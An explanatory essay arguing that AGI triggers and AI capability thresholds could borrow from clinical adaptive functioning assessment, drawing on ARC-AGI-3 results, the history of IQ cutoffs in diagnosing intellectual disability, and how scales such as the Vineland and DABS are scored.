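# Adaptive functioning assessment as a model for AI capability thresholds

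## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Adaptive functioning, also called adaptive behaviour, is how well a person meets the everyday demands of independent life for their age and community. Clinicians assess it when they diagnose intellectual disability, which begins in childhood or adolescence and involves significant limits in both intellectual and adaptive functioning. They once relied mainly on IQ cutoffs, but now also look for evidence of everyday functioning. Since 2013, those who follow the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, have graded the severity of the disability by adaptive functioning.

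People who write rules for advanced AI have a similar measurement problem. Some contracts and company policies contain a trigger, a stated condition that changes rights or duties once it is met. Sometimes the condition is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as humans across most cognitive work, though nobody has found a definition that everyone accepts. Somebody then has to decide whether a particular system meets the condition. The most readily available evidence is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Models now pass benchmarks faster than people can agree on what passing shows.

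ARC-AGI-3 is a good example. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how AI copes with unfamiliar problems, announced it on 25 March 2026. It is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. On 1 May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Four months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its reasoning between requests. With that software, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

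ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and the real world mostly doesn't. Before any model had come close, Lukas Donkers, a developer of the games, had warned in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving the benchmark would not mean AGI, though failing to solve it was informative. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a rule-out test, which can show that a capability is absent but not that it is present. Such a test stops being useful once a model passes it, which is also when the parties to a trigger start arguing.

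Others were readier to say that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Five days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, which TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counted as his second such declaration that year. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. It also lists uneven results for Astra: 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to office work.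 Whether these results amount to AGI depends on which threshold the reader accepts.

Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, discussed the launch alongside the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Evidence for meeting that definition ought to be about work, but OpenAI left GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable work, out of the launch materials. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* described the omission as odd. People also disagree about whether a given model meets the charter's definition. Around the turn of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, already did. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, denied it and asked for clearer milestones. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming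 "AGI" is imminent*, found that verdicts vary even more across definitions, since by some older ones AGI came several years ago and by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

One response is to drop the term "AGI" and name the specific milestone instead. Toner proposes this in *The term AGI is almost useless*, with examples such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. Safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards, already do roughly this. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards. Narrower conditions are an improvement because they leave less to dispute, but they don't supply a test for whether they have been met. A company that commits to act once AI can replace its researchers still needs a way to determine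 whether AI can replace them.

### IQ scores and everyday functioning

An IQ score gives a person's position in a population. Test makers scale the results so that the population mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread: in a normal distribution, the bell curve, about 68% of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. To place a score, subtract the mean and divide by 15. For a score of 70 that gives

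(70 − 100) / 15 = −2,

or two standard deviations below the mean. About 2.3% of a normal population falls under that point, roughly one person in 44. The National Academies found broad agreement among the major diagnostic systems on a line at about this level, with more or less flexibility around it. The flexibility is not trivial. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, in AAIDD's *Defining Criteria for Intellectual Disability*, treats a score of around 70, or as high as 75, as a sign of significant limitation. A score of 75 lies 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, and about 4.8% of a normal population falls under it. Five points of IQ double the number of people below the line.

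A benchmark percentage is usually the share of problems a model solved. Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, doesn't show how many people would have done better. To compare a model with humans, researchers have to test humans too, and choose which ones.

Adaptive functioning is harder to assess in an office. AAIDD describes it as the conceptual, social and practical skills that people learn and perform in their everyday lives, and lists money both as a concept and as something a person uses. A psychologist can ask a man what change he should get from a ten-pound note, and he may answer correctly. Adaptive functioning concerns whether he counts his change in a shop with a queue behind him, and whether he has enough left for the rent at the end of the month. A person may be able to do either without the other. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, goes further,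 saying that it is not really possible to match an IQ to a level of function, and that the ability to meet daily demands, such as managing a home or keeping a schedule, better predicts independence. The article is about autistic people in particular, many of whom have no intellectual disability.

The comparison with AI concerns methods of measurement. It does not liken disabled people to machines or imply anything about the worth or abilities of either. AAIDD tells assessors to assume that a person's limitations often coexist with strengths, and that life generally goes better with the right support over a sustained period. Clinicians assess people largely to arrange that support, whereas AGI clauses are not written to help the model. Clinicians also look for people who fall below a line, while the parties to an AGI trigger want to know whether a system has risen above one. A method that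 reliably detects difficulty may not be good at certifying competence.

### The argument in five premises

The proposal is that AGI triggers and capability thresholds should measure sustained real-world work instead of test scores, much as clinicians stopped letting the IQ score decide by itself. As an argument it has five premises:

1. A trigger should track what a system does in the world.
2. Test scores and everyday performance differ enough to matter.
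3. Assessors can measure everyday performance reliably and fairly.
4. Typical performance is a good guide to the value or danger at stake.
5. The evidence arrives early enough to act on.

The proposal needs each of its premises for a different reason. One premise, that a trigger should track what a system does in the world, is a judgement about what triggers are for. It seems easy to accept when the condition is about economically valuable work, as in OpenAI's charter, but it is less obvious when a developer wants to know what a model could do in the wrong hands before anyone has tried to misuse it.

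If test scores closely tracked everyday performance, the proposal would be harmless but wasteful, because a benchmark takes days and a record of real work takes months. The proposal's value therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap between the two. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) likens intelligence benchmarks to IQ tests and describes them as an unstable foundation for evaluating AI systems. Astra's scores support this view, with near-perfect results in mathematics and much weaker ones on office-type tasks. But those weaker results also come from benchmarks, so they show only that performance can differ from one test to another. Evidence from actual work is needed to show that it also differs between tests and everyday use.

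Clinicians have the most to offer on reliable and fair measurement, because they have spent decades on its practical difficulties. They cannot follow a person around for a year, so they rely heavily on an informant, someone who knows the person well and reports on their everyday behaviour. They have had to learn how informants go wrong. An AI system also has informants, including its developer, its customers and the staff who work beside it, and several of these have a financial interest in the result. The informants would also have to agree on how much support to allow, meaning the help, tools or supervision a person or system uses to reach a given level of performance. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, differ by 37 points, mostly because of the software around the model.

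Typical performance is what a person or system usually does in ordinary conditions, while best performance is the most it can do with full effort and favourable conditions. IQ tests are designed to measure best performance, and adaptive assessments typical performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws a related distinction for AI between capabilities, where a higher level consistently improves results, and propensities, which are a model's systematic tendencies to behave in particular ways and can do harm when too strong or too weak. What a system usually does depends on both. Typical performance is probably the right measure for a firm deciding whether to use the system, but it may be nearly irrelevant to a government worried about a single catastrophic cyberattack, since one success in a thousand attempts could be enough.

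A record of sustained work also covers only the past, and AI capabilities can change quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in four months. If an assessment needed a year of observation, users would already have replaced the model by the time the results were ready.

Nobody seems to have published a worked-out version of this proposal, with named domains, informants, norms and a cutoff, though related ideas exist. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a computer trains for a job, such as call centre operator, and then takes calls with ongoing feedback. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The work is real or close to it, but the test is still an arranged examination. Every's *Toward a Definition of AGI* instead looks at ordinary use and says AGI arrives when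 people keep their agents running around the clock. This is closer in spirit to an adaptive functioning assessment, but it includes no way to grade what the agents get done.

The best-known AI threshold borrowed from psychology draws on intelligence testing rather than adaptive functioning assessment. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It separately tests the kinds of ability that intelligence tests cover, including long-term memory, visual processing and speed. The battery has no separate category for self-direction, which AAIDD counts among the adaptive skills. This seems a strange omission when the system being tested is supposed to work on its own.

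### Three uses of a trigger

The importance of each premise depends on what the trigger is for. One use is to divide money and rights, as in the clause that once tied parts of OpenAI and Microsoft's partnership to AGI. The two parties have opposed interests, so they need a finding that both will accept and that a court could review if they don't. They can tolerate a late finding because they can settle accounts afterwards. The main difficulty is measuring fairly, since each side gains from a particular answer and one of them controls the model.

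A trigger can also start safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework, called the preparedness framework, has a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. Fried reports that the company had earlier slowed the release to add safety testing, after judging that the model could reach the threshold, and that it then limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI took these steps before the public had the model, so no record of everyday public use could have informed the decision. When a trigger is used to start safeguards, the most important issues are when the evidence becomes available and whether typical performance is the right thing to look at.

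The remaining use is the public declaration. When reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI, he answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. A public declaration of AGI changes nobody's legal rights, which may be why it needs so little evidence. It can still influence investors, customers and legislators, and the people best placed to make one tend to have something to sell. Asking them for a record of sustained work would be a small burden, and waiting for it would do hardly any harm.

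## How everyday functioning entered the definition of intellectual disability

People judged intellectual disability by everyday functioning long before IQ tests existed. In 1534 an English legal writer, Fitz-Herbert, described an "idiot" as someone who could not count twenty pence, tell how old he was or understand what would bring him profit or loss. *Classification in Mental Retardation* (Grossman, 1983), a diagnostic manual of the American specialist association now called AAIDD, quotes the passage. "Idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" later became technical terms, as did "mental retardation". US federal law replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in 2010. The National Research Council's *Mental Retardation* (2002) describes adaptive behaviour as integral to the definition throughout its history, though sometimes unstated.

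Everyday judgements of intellectual disability varied from place to place. In the Middle Ages, according to Grossman, neighbours might tolerate a person with the disability as a fool, favour him as an innocent or persecute him as a witch. Grossman writes that testing appealed to later clinicians because watching someone at school or work for long enough is expensive, and everyday life is nearly impossible to standardise for fair comparisons. The IQ test was a reform that addressed real faults in the older method. Anyone who judges AI by its everyday work has to deal with the same faults.

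### Mental age and social maturity

Alfred Binet developed the first usable intelligence test in Paris in 1905, to find schoolchildren who needed help. He sorted questions by the age at which most children could answer them. A child who passed the questions typical of eight-year-olds had a mental age of eight, whatever their real age. The early IQ was a ratio:

IQ = (mental age / actual age) × 100.

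A twelve-year-old with a mental age of eight therefore scored 67, and a six-year-old with the same mental age scored 133. American clinicians used these results to sort people into three classes. The State of Minnesota's *1950s and 1960s* dates a mental-age version of the classes to 1910. Grossman gives their approximate IQ cutoffs as 25, 50 and 75.

The ratio works badly for adults, because mental growth slows while age keeps rising. A forty-year-old with a mental age of sixteen would score 40, which is absurd. Test makers eventually dropped the ratio and scored people by their position among others of the same age. This fixed the calculation but didn't settle what the score meant. Binet had protested against treating it as a fixed quantity. *Larry P. v. Riles* (Peckham, 1979), a federal court ruling on school placement, recounts that Lewis Terman of Stanford, who adapted the test for the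 United States, treated the score this way. Terman expected testing to bring tens of thousands of people under society's "surveillance and protection" and to discourage them from having children.

Between about 1920 and 1950, several clinicians who worked with these people took an interest in how differently those with the same mental age or IQ managed everyday life. One was the psychologist Edgar Doll. Minnesota State University Moorhead's *Adaptive Behavior* dates his Vineland Social Maturity Scale, the ancestor of today's rating scales, to 1935. The scale covered what people did for themselves and with others, and it gave a social age, analogous to mental age. *A Comparison of Adaptive Behaviors among Mentally Retarded and Normal Individuals* credits Doll with making social achievement a leading criterion when professionals still relied on test scores alone. The association didn't add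 everyday functioning to its definition for another quarter of a century.

### Moving the IQ line

The association's 1959 manual, revised in 1961, required both low measured intelligence and impaired everyday adaptation for a diagnosis. The first version described the impairment in terms of maturation, learning and social adjustment, which the revision grouped together as "adaptive behaviour". The committee also raised the IQ cutoff from the traditional 70 or so to one standard deviation below the mean, which is 85 on most tests.

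This put almost 15 percent of the population under the line by Grossman's figure, or 15.9% by the normal curve. The committee knew that many people with scores between 70 and 85 managed perfectly well, but this didn't worry it much, because the diagnosis also required impaired adaptation. Evidence about everyday life would exclude most of the people under the IQ line.

That plan needed a good measure of everyday functioning, which clinicians did not have. Even in 1973, the association's own Adaptive Behavior Scale was not widely available and had no norms for children living outside residential institutions. The 1973 manual instead offered a table of illustrations that one committee member had drawn up and used. Clinicians argued over the IQ cutoff of 85 at national conferences and in local staff meetings, and in 1973 the committee moved it back to two standard deviations below the mean.

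The effect on the numbers was large:

- below one standard deviation (IQ 85): about 15.9% of people, or 159 in every 1,000
- below two standard deviations (IQ 70): about 2.3% of people, or 23 in every 1,000

Six out of seven people below the old IQ cutoff were above the new one. These figures count people who met the IQ condition, not people with a diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association's *Intellectual Disability (Intellectual Developmental Disorder)* (2013), the entry in DSM-5, puts prevalence at about 1%, less than half the share of people with IQs below 70. The everyday functioning criterion probably accounts for some of that gap, and people who were never assessed may account for some of it too.

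The 1973 committee kept the everyday criterion and stressed that both deficits had to be present at the same time. But it solved over-inclusion by tightening the IQ criterion, which clinicians could measure. Without a usable instrument for measuring everyday functioning, the second criterion had not been enough to make a generous IQ cutoff acceptable. An AI trigger that combined a benchmark score with a loosely worded requirement about real work could easily have the same problem.

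The committee's wording, "under two standard deviations", meant a score of 67 or below on the Stanford-Binet test, whose standard deviation was 16, and 69 or below on the Wechsler tests, where it was 15. In 1983 the association replaced these figures with "approximately 70", because they implied more precision than the tests had. It also allowed clinicians to go up to 75, particularly in schools. People who scored just above the cutoff usually had no right to services meant for people with the diagnosis.

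### Children who failed only at school

While specialists argued about the IQ cutoff, teachers and parents complained about which children schools placed below it. In 1969 the President's Committee on Mental Retardation, which advised the US government, helped convene a three-day conference on inner-city education for 92 teachers, officials, parents and researchers. The conference report introduced the "6-hour retarded child", who was "retarded from 9 to 3, five days a week" because of an IQ score but might cope exceptionally well the rest of the time. Wilson Riles, a California education official, told the conference that his state placed children with Spanish surnames in special education at about three times the rate for white "Anglo" children, and Black children at nearly four times the Anglo rate.

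The participants recommended that assessors look at how a child behaved at home and in the neighbourhood, and that schools not apply the label if this behaviour did not fit the test score. They also wanted teachers to try to remedy the problem before anyone made a final diagnosis. Their evidence was mostly professional experience. The report has no measurements of how the children managed at home, so it cannot show how many were coping well.

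It is also disputed whether the six-hour child shows that the test was wrong. School is an everyday demand on children, so a child who fails there is failing at part of ordinary life, even if the school is largely to blame, as the participants thought it was. One participant opposed the label but accepted that such a child might still need a special class. DSM-5 is not quite consistent on whether difficulty in one setting is enough. Its formal criterion requires limitations "across multiple environments", which would exclude a child who struggles only in class, but the explanation that follows counts a need for support in "one or more life settings", which could include the same child. Anyone who judged an AI model by its everyday work would also have to decide which settings count.

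The dispute reached court in 1971, when the parents of six Black children in San Francisco sued over California's classes for the "educable mentally retarded". These classes put social adjustment and simple job skills ahead of academic work. A study in Riverside by the sociologist Jane Mercer found that fewer than 20% of the children placed in them returned to ordinary classes. Judge Robert Peckham's ruling in the case contains some unusually good evidence about what happens when officials move a cutoff.

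In 1970 the state had lowered the maximum IQ for these classes from between 75 and 85, depending on the district, to about 70, and ordered schools to retest the children already in them. These changes cut enrolment by two thirds, from 57,148 in 1968–69 to 19,289 in 1976–77, but the Black share of enrolment barely moved, from 25.5% to 25.4%. Black children made up only about a tenth of all pupils.

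Peckham traced this largely to the tests. Black children scored on average about one standard deviation below white children, and the publishers had standardised the tests mainly on white, middle-class groups. The scores also predicted Black children's grades less well. Mercer compared IQ scores from 1967 with classroom grades from 1968 and found a correlation of 0.46 for white children and 0.20 for Black children. The square of each correlation gives the share of the variation in grades that the scores accounted for, which was about 21% for white children and 4% for Black children.

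California law had required an estimate of adaptive behaviour since 1971, including a home visit if the parents agreed. The state later examined records from 26 districts where Black children were heavily over-represented. About a third of the files had no estimate of adaptive behaviour, even on a generous reading of what counted as one, and 16 of 25 districts admitted making little or no use of such information. In the San Francisco sample, 46 of 47 files included an IQ score, but only 23 included even a request for adaptive behaviour information. Peckham blamed the "lure of the single, seemingly precise and objective measure". These districts already had a problem, so the rest of California may have done better, but their schools often ignored the legal requirement because an IQ score was easier to get.

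Peckham ruled for the families in 1979 and barred California from using IQ tests to place Black children in these classes. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Larry P. v. Riles*, an appeals court upheld the ban in 1984 but rejected the finding that the state had discriminated on purpose. In 1980 John Grady, a federal judge in Chicago, went through the tests item by item and reached a decision that conflicted with Peckham's.

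California's experience without the tests was also mixed. The state had stopped using them for placement in 1975, and schools turned to developmental history, classroom work and adaptive behaviour. Administrators told the court that they had noticed no increase in wrong placements. In the districts with most of the state's Black pupils, the Black share of new placements fell from 50% to 46%. Statisticians considered the drop too large to be due to chance, but Peckham himself observed that nobody had validated the new methods either. Everyday evidence may well have been fairer than the tests, but it removed only a little of the disparity.

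### From IQ bands to support

Everyday functioning now counted towards the diagnosis, but it had no official role in grading severity. Under the 1983 manual, a clinician first established that the person had an adaptive deficit, then measured intelligence and decided whether it was significantly low. The clinician then graded severity by IQ: mild from about 50–55 up to 70, moderate from 35–40 up to 50–55, severe from 20–25 up to 35–40, and profound below that. The bands overlapped to leave room for judgement, so a person with an IQ of 53 could be classed as mild or moderate.

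The association abandoned these bands in 1992 and instead rated the support a person needed as intermittent, limited, extensive or pervasive. It reasoned that a disability depends partly on a person's surroundings. Someone who gets to work alone in a city with frequent buses may need a driver after moving to a village, even though their IQ is the same. To diagnose the condition, clinicians now looked for an IQ of about 70 to 75 or below and limitations in at least two of ten skill areas, among them communication, self-care, work and self-direction. The Donald Beasley Institute in New Zealand noted that some Americans with intellectual disabilities had approved the new definition but disliked the name "mental retardation", which the association kept until 2007.

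Critics soon objected that the new scheme was hard to measure. No existing scale covered all ten areas, so clinicians had to piece the evidence together, and they had no norms for distinguishing limited from extensive support. Two psychologists given the same IQ score would usually choose the same band, though the band may have revealed little about the person's life. The association kept the support levels in later manuals, but *Crystallized and fluid intelligence of university students with intellectual disability* points out that the association did not intend them as the same kind of classification system as the IQ bands.

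In 2002 the association revised its diagnostic criteria, replacing the ten areas with three broader kinds of skill, conceptual, social and practical. It also gave adaptive behaviour its first statistical cutoff, like the one for IQ, 43 years after impaired adaptation first became a formal requirement. A person now had to score at least two standard deviations below the mean on a standardised measure, either overall or in one of the three kinds of skill.

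Psychiatrists went on grading severity by IQ for another decade. Lambregts-Rommelse, Masselink and colleagues (2023), in *The associations between IQ and adaptive functioning indicators with an intellectual disability*, explain why psychiatrists stopped. Clinicians had found that the IQ bands did not reliably match the support people needed, because people with different IQs could have similar difficulties in daily life. IQ tests also distinguish poorly between people at the bottom of the scale. On the normal curve, fewer than one person in 30,000 scores below 40, so a test maker who tries out a test on a few thousand people will have almost nobody in that range for comparison.

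In 2013, DSM-5 therefore began grading severity by adaptive functioning instead of IQ. It kept IQ in the diagnosis, with a range of 65 to 75, which is 70 plus or minus five points for measurement error. It also warned clinicians that an IQ score may be a poor guide to reasoning in real situations. Someone who scores above 70 may have such poor social judgement that they function like a person with a lower score. Under the same entry, a person who has gained lasting skills and manages alone may no longer have the condition, but a person who manages only because a carer is there may still have it.

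It was unclear how far clinicians could stretch the IQ condition. In *Intellectual disability's DSM-5 debut*, Kaufmann (2013) thought that an autistic person with an IQ of 80 to 85 might now also be diagnosed with intellectual disability. Kaufmann had served on the group that worked on the criteria, so the opinion deserves some weight, but it is hard to reconcile with a stated range that ends at 75. Following it would also have returned clinicians, for some autistic people, to the IQ line that the American association gave up in 1973.

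### Whether one deficit must cause the other

For a diagnosis of intellectual disability, DSM-5 required that a person's adaptive deficits be "directly related" to their intellectual impairments, and this wording caused several years of argument. The idea behind it is reasonable. If a woman with an IQ of 68 can't manage her money because she is severely depressed, or because nobody ever let her handle any, the diagnosis seems to misdescribe her difficulty, even though she has both intellectual and adaptive deficits.

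The objection is that clinicians usually cannot tell what caused a person's adaptive deficits. Disability Scoop's *Psychiatrists Considering Change To Intellectual Disability Criteria* reports that AAIDD asked the American Psychiatric Association in 2018 to delete the sentence. The psychiatrists instead proposed a stronger one that described the adaptive deficits as "a consequence of" the intellectual ones. Margaret Nygren, who led AAIDD, answered that no research supported this, and that nobody could separate the effects of low intelligence from those of poor schooling or mental illness. A strict reading would deny the diagnosis, and the services that depend on it, to people who plainly needed them. Lawyers for Texas had already used the sentence in a death penalty case, attributing a man's adaptive deficits to a lack of opportunities to learn.

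Research on intelligence and adaptive behavior gives Nygren some support. *Examining the Relationship between Adaptive Behavior and Intelligence* treats them as distinct. *Adaptive Behavior as an Alternative Outcome to Intelligence Quotient* reports that they are correlated but that autistic people with high IQs can have serious adaptive difficulties. Low intelligence must often cause adaptive deficits, but since people can have these deficits without it, the cause in any one person is very hard to establish.

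The American Psychiatric Association dropped the sentence from DSM-5-TR, the 2022 revision. PsychiatryOnline's *Clinically Important changes to criteria sets in DSM-5-TR* gives the official reason: readers might have thought they needed evidence beyond a careful clinical assessment. That misreading could have led to patients losing support and being harmed in the courts. The revision leaves the causal theory undecided, so a clinician has to establish that intellectual and adaptive deficits are both present and began during development, but need not prove that one produced the other. People who write AI triggers could similarly require both a capability and a record of work, without having to show which abilities inside the model produced the record.

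### What happened to IQ

Every manual from 1959 onwards has required both low intelligence and poor everyday functioning for a diagnosis of intellectual disability, so everyday functioning never replaced IQ. A man with an IQ of 65 who holds a job and runs his own home does not meet the definition, nor does a man with an IQ of 110 who can't do either. *Intellectual Disability (Intellectual Developmental Disorder)*, the current clinical guide by Marazzi, Williams and Ji, still lists both limitations and notes that DSM-5 has no IQ cutoffs for severity.

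The newest manuals keep this arrangement, with some differences over severity. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, came into effect in January 2022 and uses the term "disorders of intellectual development". It requires both intellectual functioning and adaptive behaviour to be about two standard deviations or more below the mean. Where no suitable tests exist, clinicians may rely on descriptions of behaviour. They still use both criteria to grade mild and moderate cases, but separate severe from profound by adaptive behaviour alone. AAIDD's 2021 manual also keeps the two conditions, and raises the age by which the disability must begin from 18 to 22.

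Everyday functioning replaced IQ only in rating the severity of intellectual disability, completely in DSM-5 and partly in ICD-11. Clinicians have always kept the IQ test for the diagnosis itself. A contract clause that depends on whether AGI has arrived is much more like the diagnosis than the severity rating, because it needs a yes or no answer. The clinical example therefore better supports adding a record of sustained work to benchmark scores than replacing the scores with such a record.

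## What an adaptive behaviour scale measures

To grade a disability by everyday functioning, clinicians use an adaptive behaviour scale, which is a long list of activities such as washing up or catching a bus. An informant, often a parent, carer or teacher, reports how often the person does each one, and the clinician doesn't usually observe them directly. The clinician then converts the answers into a score that compares the person with other people, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. IQ scores have the same mean and standard deviation, which makes the two kinds of score look more alike than they are.

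### Conceptual, social and practical skills

The current American and international manuals all divide adaptive behaviour into three domains. AAIDD's *Diagnostic Adaptive Behavior Scale (DABS)*, which describes the association's own instrument, lists what belongs in each:

- **Conceptual:** literacy, self-direction, and concepts of number, money and time.
- **Social:** getting on with people, responsibility, self-esteem, solving social problems, obeying rules and laws, and not being gullible or easily victimised.
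- **Practical:** personal care, work skills, using money, safety, health care, travel, keeping to a schedule and using the telephone.

Some of what an adaptive behaviour scale measures would never come up in an IQ test. A woman may be able to explain exactly how a confidence trick works and still give her bank details to a friendly stranger on the phone. When AAIDD (2018) launched the DABS, it advertised that other standardised instruments did not measure gullibility, naivety or skills with technology.

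Conceptual skills are the closest to what IQ tests cover. *Examining the Relationship between Adaptive Behavior and Intelligence* compared the IQ and DABS scores of 57 people aged 4 to 21. IQ had a correlation of 0.64 with conceptual skills, 0.39 with practical skills and 0.28 with social skills, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. With so few people, the social correlation could be due to chance. A deficit in one domain can be enough for a diagnosis, and a single overall score could hide that deficit.

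### From everyday activities to a score

The best-known scale is the Vineland-3, published in 2016 and descended from Edgar Doll's 1935 scale. Its main domains are communication, daily living skills and socialisation, which roughly match the conceptual, practical and social domains. According to Pearson's *Publication Summary Form*, a clinician can interview a caregiver, or a caregiver or teacher can fill in a form. The longest interview takes about 40 to 50 minutes. Most activities get 2 points if the person usually does them, 1 if they sometimes do and 0 if they never do.

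The rules behind those ratings are strict. They are clearest in Pearson's *Vineland-4 Pilot Manual* (2026), which sets out the trial version of the next edition. The person has to do the whole activity without another person's help or reminders. A boy who washes his hair but always needs his father to rinse it scores zero for washing and rinsing his hair. "Usually" means usually when the situation calls for it. A tenant who has to write to the landlord only twice a year, and does so unprompted both times, can still get full marks. The informant is in effect estimating a fraction:

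times the person did it unaided / times it needed doing.

This estimate is least reliable for activities that people rarely need to do. For an activity such as making a medical appointment, Pearson allows a rating of "sometimes" if the person has done it alone at least once. Informants may also guess at behaviour they haven't seen if they mark the answer as a guess.

The pilot version also has a new domain for work, with separate ratings for practical skills, dealing with colleagues and customers, and self-management. To be eligible, a person must be 16 or over and have had a job or regular volunteer post for at least ten hours a week, for at least three months. This is about as close as clinical scales come to measuring sustained work. But Pearson is still trying out the questions, so the pilot does not yet give scores that clinicians can use.

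The ABAS-3, published in 2015, is the Vineland's main rival. ACER's *Adaptive Behaviour Assessment System*, a sales page from an Australian test supplier, describes 11 skill areas, most of them grouped under the same three domains, and five forms for different ages and respondents. Parents, teachers, day-care staff and work supervisors can fill in the forms, and adults can rate themselves. Each form takes 15 to 20 minutes. A rating of 0 means that the person cannot perform the behaviour, 1 that they never or almost never do it when needed, 2 that they sometimes do, and 3 that they always or almost always do.

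A raw total means little until the clinician compares it with the totals of people of the same age. Pearson collected norms for the Vineland-3's interview from 2,560 people, matched to the US population by sex, education, ethnicity and region. The youngest age bands in Pearson's *Vineland-3 Appendixes B-E* (2016) are very narrow, and the first table covers only the first month of life.

An invented example shows the steps. Marta is 25, and her sister rates her on 20 household activities. She marks nine as "usually", six as "sometimes" and five as "never", so the raw score is

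(9 × 2) + (6 × 1) + (5 × 0) = 24 out of 40.

Suppose people of Marta's age average 33, with a standard deviation of 4.5. Marta's score of 24 is then two standard deviations below the mean, since (24 − 33) / 4.5 = −2. The Vineland reports each part of a domain on a scale with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, so Marta gets 15 − (2 × 3) = 9. A nine-year-old with the same answers might get 15, which is average, because children are not expected to run a household.

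Daily living skills also include personal care and getting about in the community. Suppose Marta gets 12 and 9 for these, which brings the sum of the three parts to 30. The average sum is 45, and if its standard deviation is 7.5, her domain score is

100 + 15 × (30 − 45) / 7.5 = 70.

That is exactly two standard deviations below the mean, although her three results average only 1.67 below. The combined score is lower because fewer people do badly on all three measures than on any one of them. In practice, assessors use Pearson's tables instead of these formulas, but the logic is much the same.

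### A scale built around the cutoff

Tests are usually most precise near the average, because most people score there. But a diagnosis depends on whether a score is above or below a cutoff far from the average, so the DABS was designed to be most precise near that cutoff. From an initial 260 questions, 75 were kept for each of three age groups between 4 and 21, with 25 per domain.

Tassé, Thissen and colleagues (2013), in *How Item Response Theory Contributed to the Development of the DABS*, explain how they chose. Item response theory is a set of statistical models that estimate, for each question, how the chance of a given answer rises with a person's skill. The DABS has ratings from 0 to 3, and the chance of getting at least a particular rating is

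1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's skill in standard deviations from the mean, b is the skill at which the chance reaches one half, and a is how sharply the chance rises around that point. One of the questions for people aged 16 to 21 is whether they can tell the value of different banknotes. For the top rating, its a is 3.31 and its b is −1.14. Putting in different levels of skill gives these chances of a top rating:

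| Skill (standard deviations from the mean) | Chance of the top rating |
|---|---|
| −2 | 5% |
| −1 | 61% |
| 0 | 98% |
| +1 | 99.9% |

The answer is very informative about whether someone is one or two standard deviations below the mean, but nearly useless for telling an average person from a gifted one. The other conceptual questions that Tassé and colleagues print are also better at distinguishing people at the low end. Even on the hardest of them, a person only 0.37 standard deviations above the mean has an even chance of the top rating. This isn't a problem for clinicians, but it makes the questions unsuitable for an AI trigger set at the level of a skilled professional, which would need questions that separate adequate work from excellent work.

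The DABS seems to work well near its diagnostic cutoff. Balboni, Tassé and colleagues (2014), in *The Diagnostic Adaptive Behavior Scale*, judged its diagnostic efficiency very good. Balboni, Bacherini and colleagues (2022), in *Italian Diagnostic Adaptive Behavior Scale*, tested a translation that correctly identified 86% of people with intellectual disability and correctly ruled out 99% of people without it, about as well as an Italian version of the Vineland. Some of this agreement is probably built in, because the diagnosis itself requires evidence of poor adaptive functioning. Outside a clinic, where the disability is rarer, a larger share of the people the scale identifies would not have it. Among 10,000 people of whom 1% have the disability, a scale this accurate would identify 86 of them, along with 99 people who don't have it.

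### What people can do and what they do

The American psychologist Lee Cronbach divided psychological tests into those of maximum performance, here called best performance, and those of typical performance. In a test of best performance, such as an IQ test, the examiner makes the task clear, removes distractions and encourages the person to try hard. To measure typical performance, the assessor finds out what the person does when nobody has set a task. *Comparison of Adaptive Behavior Measures for Children with HFASDs* borrows a definition of adaptive functioning as the ability to "translate capacities into consistent, habitual behaviors", which includes both ideas.

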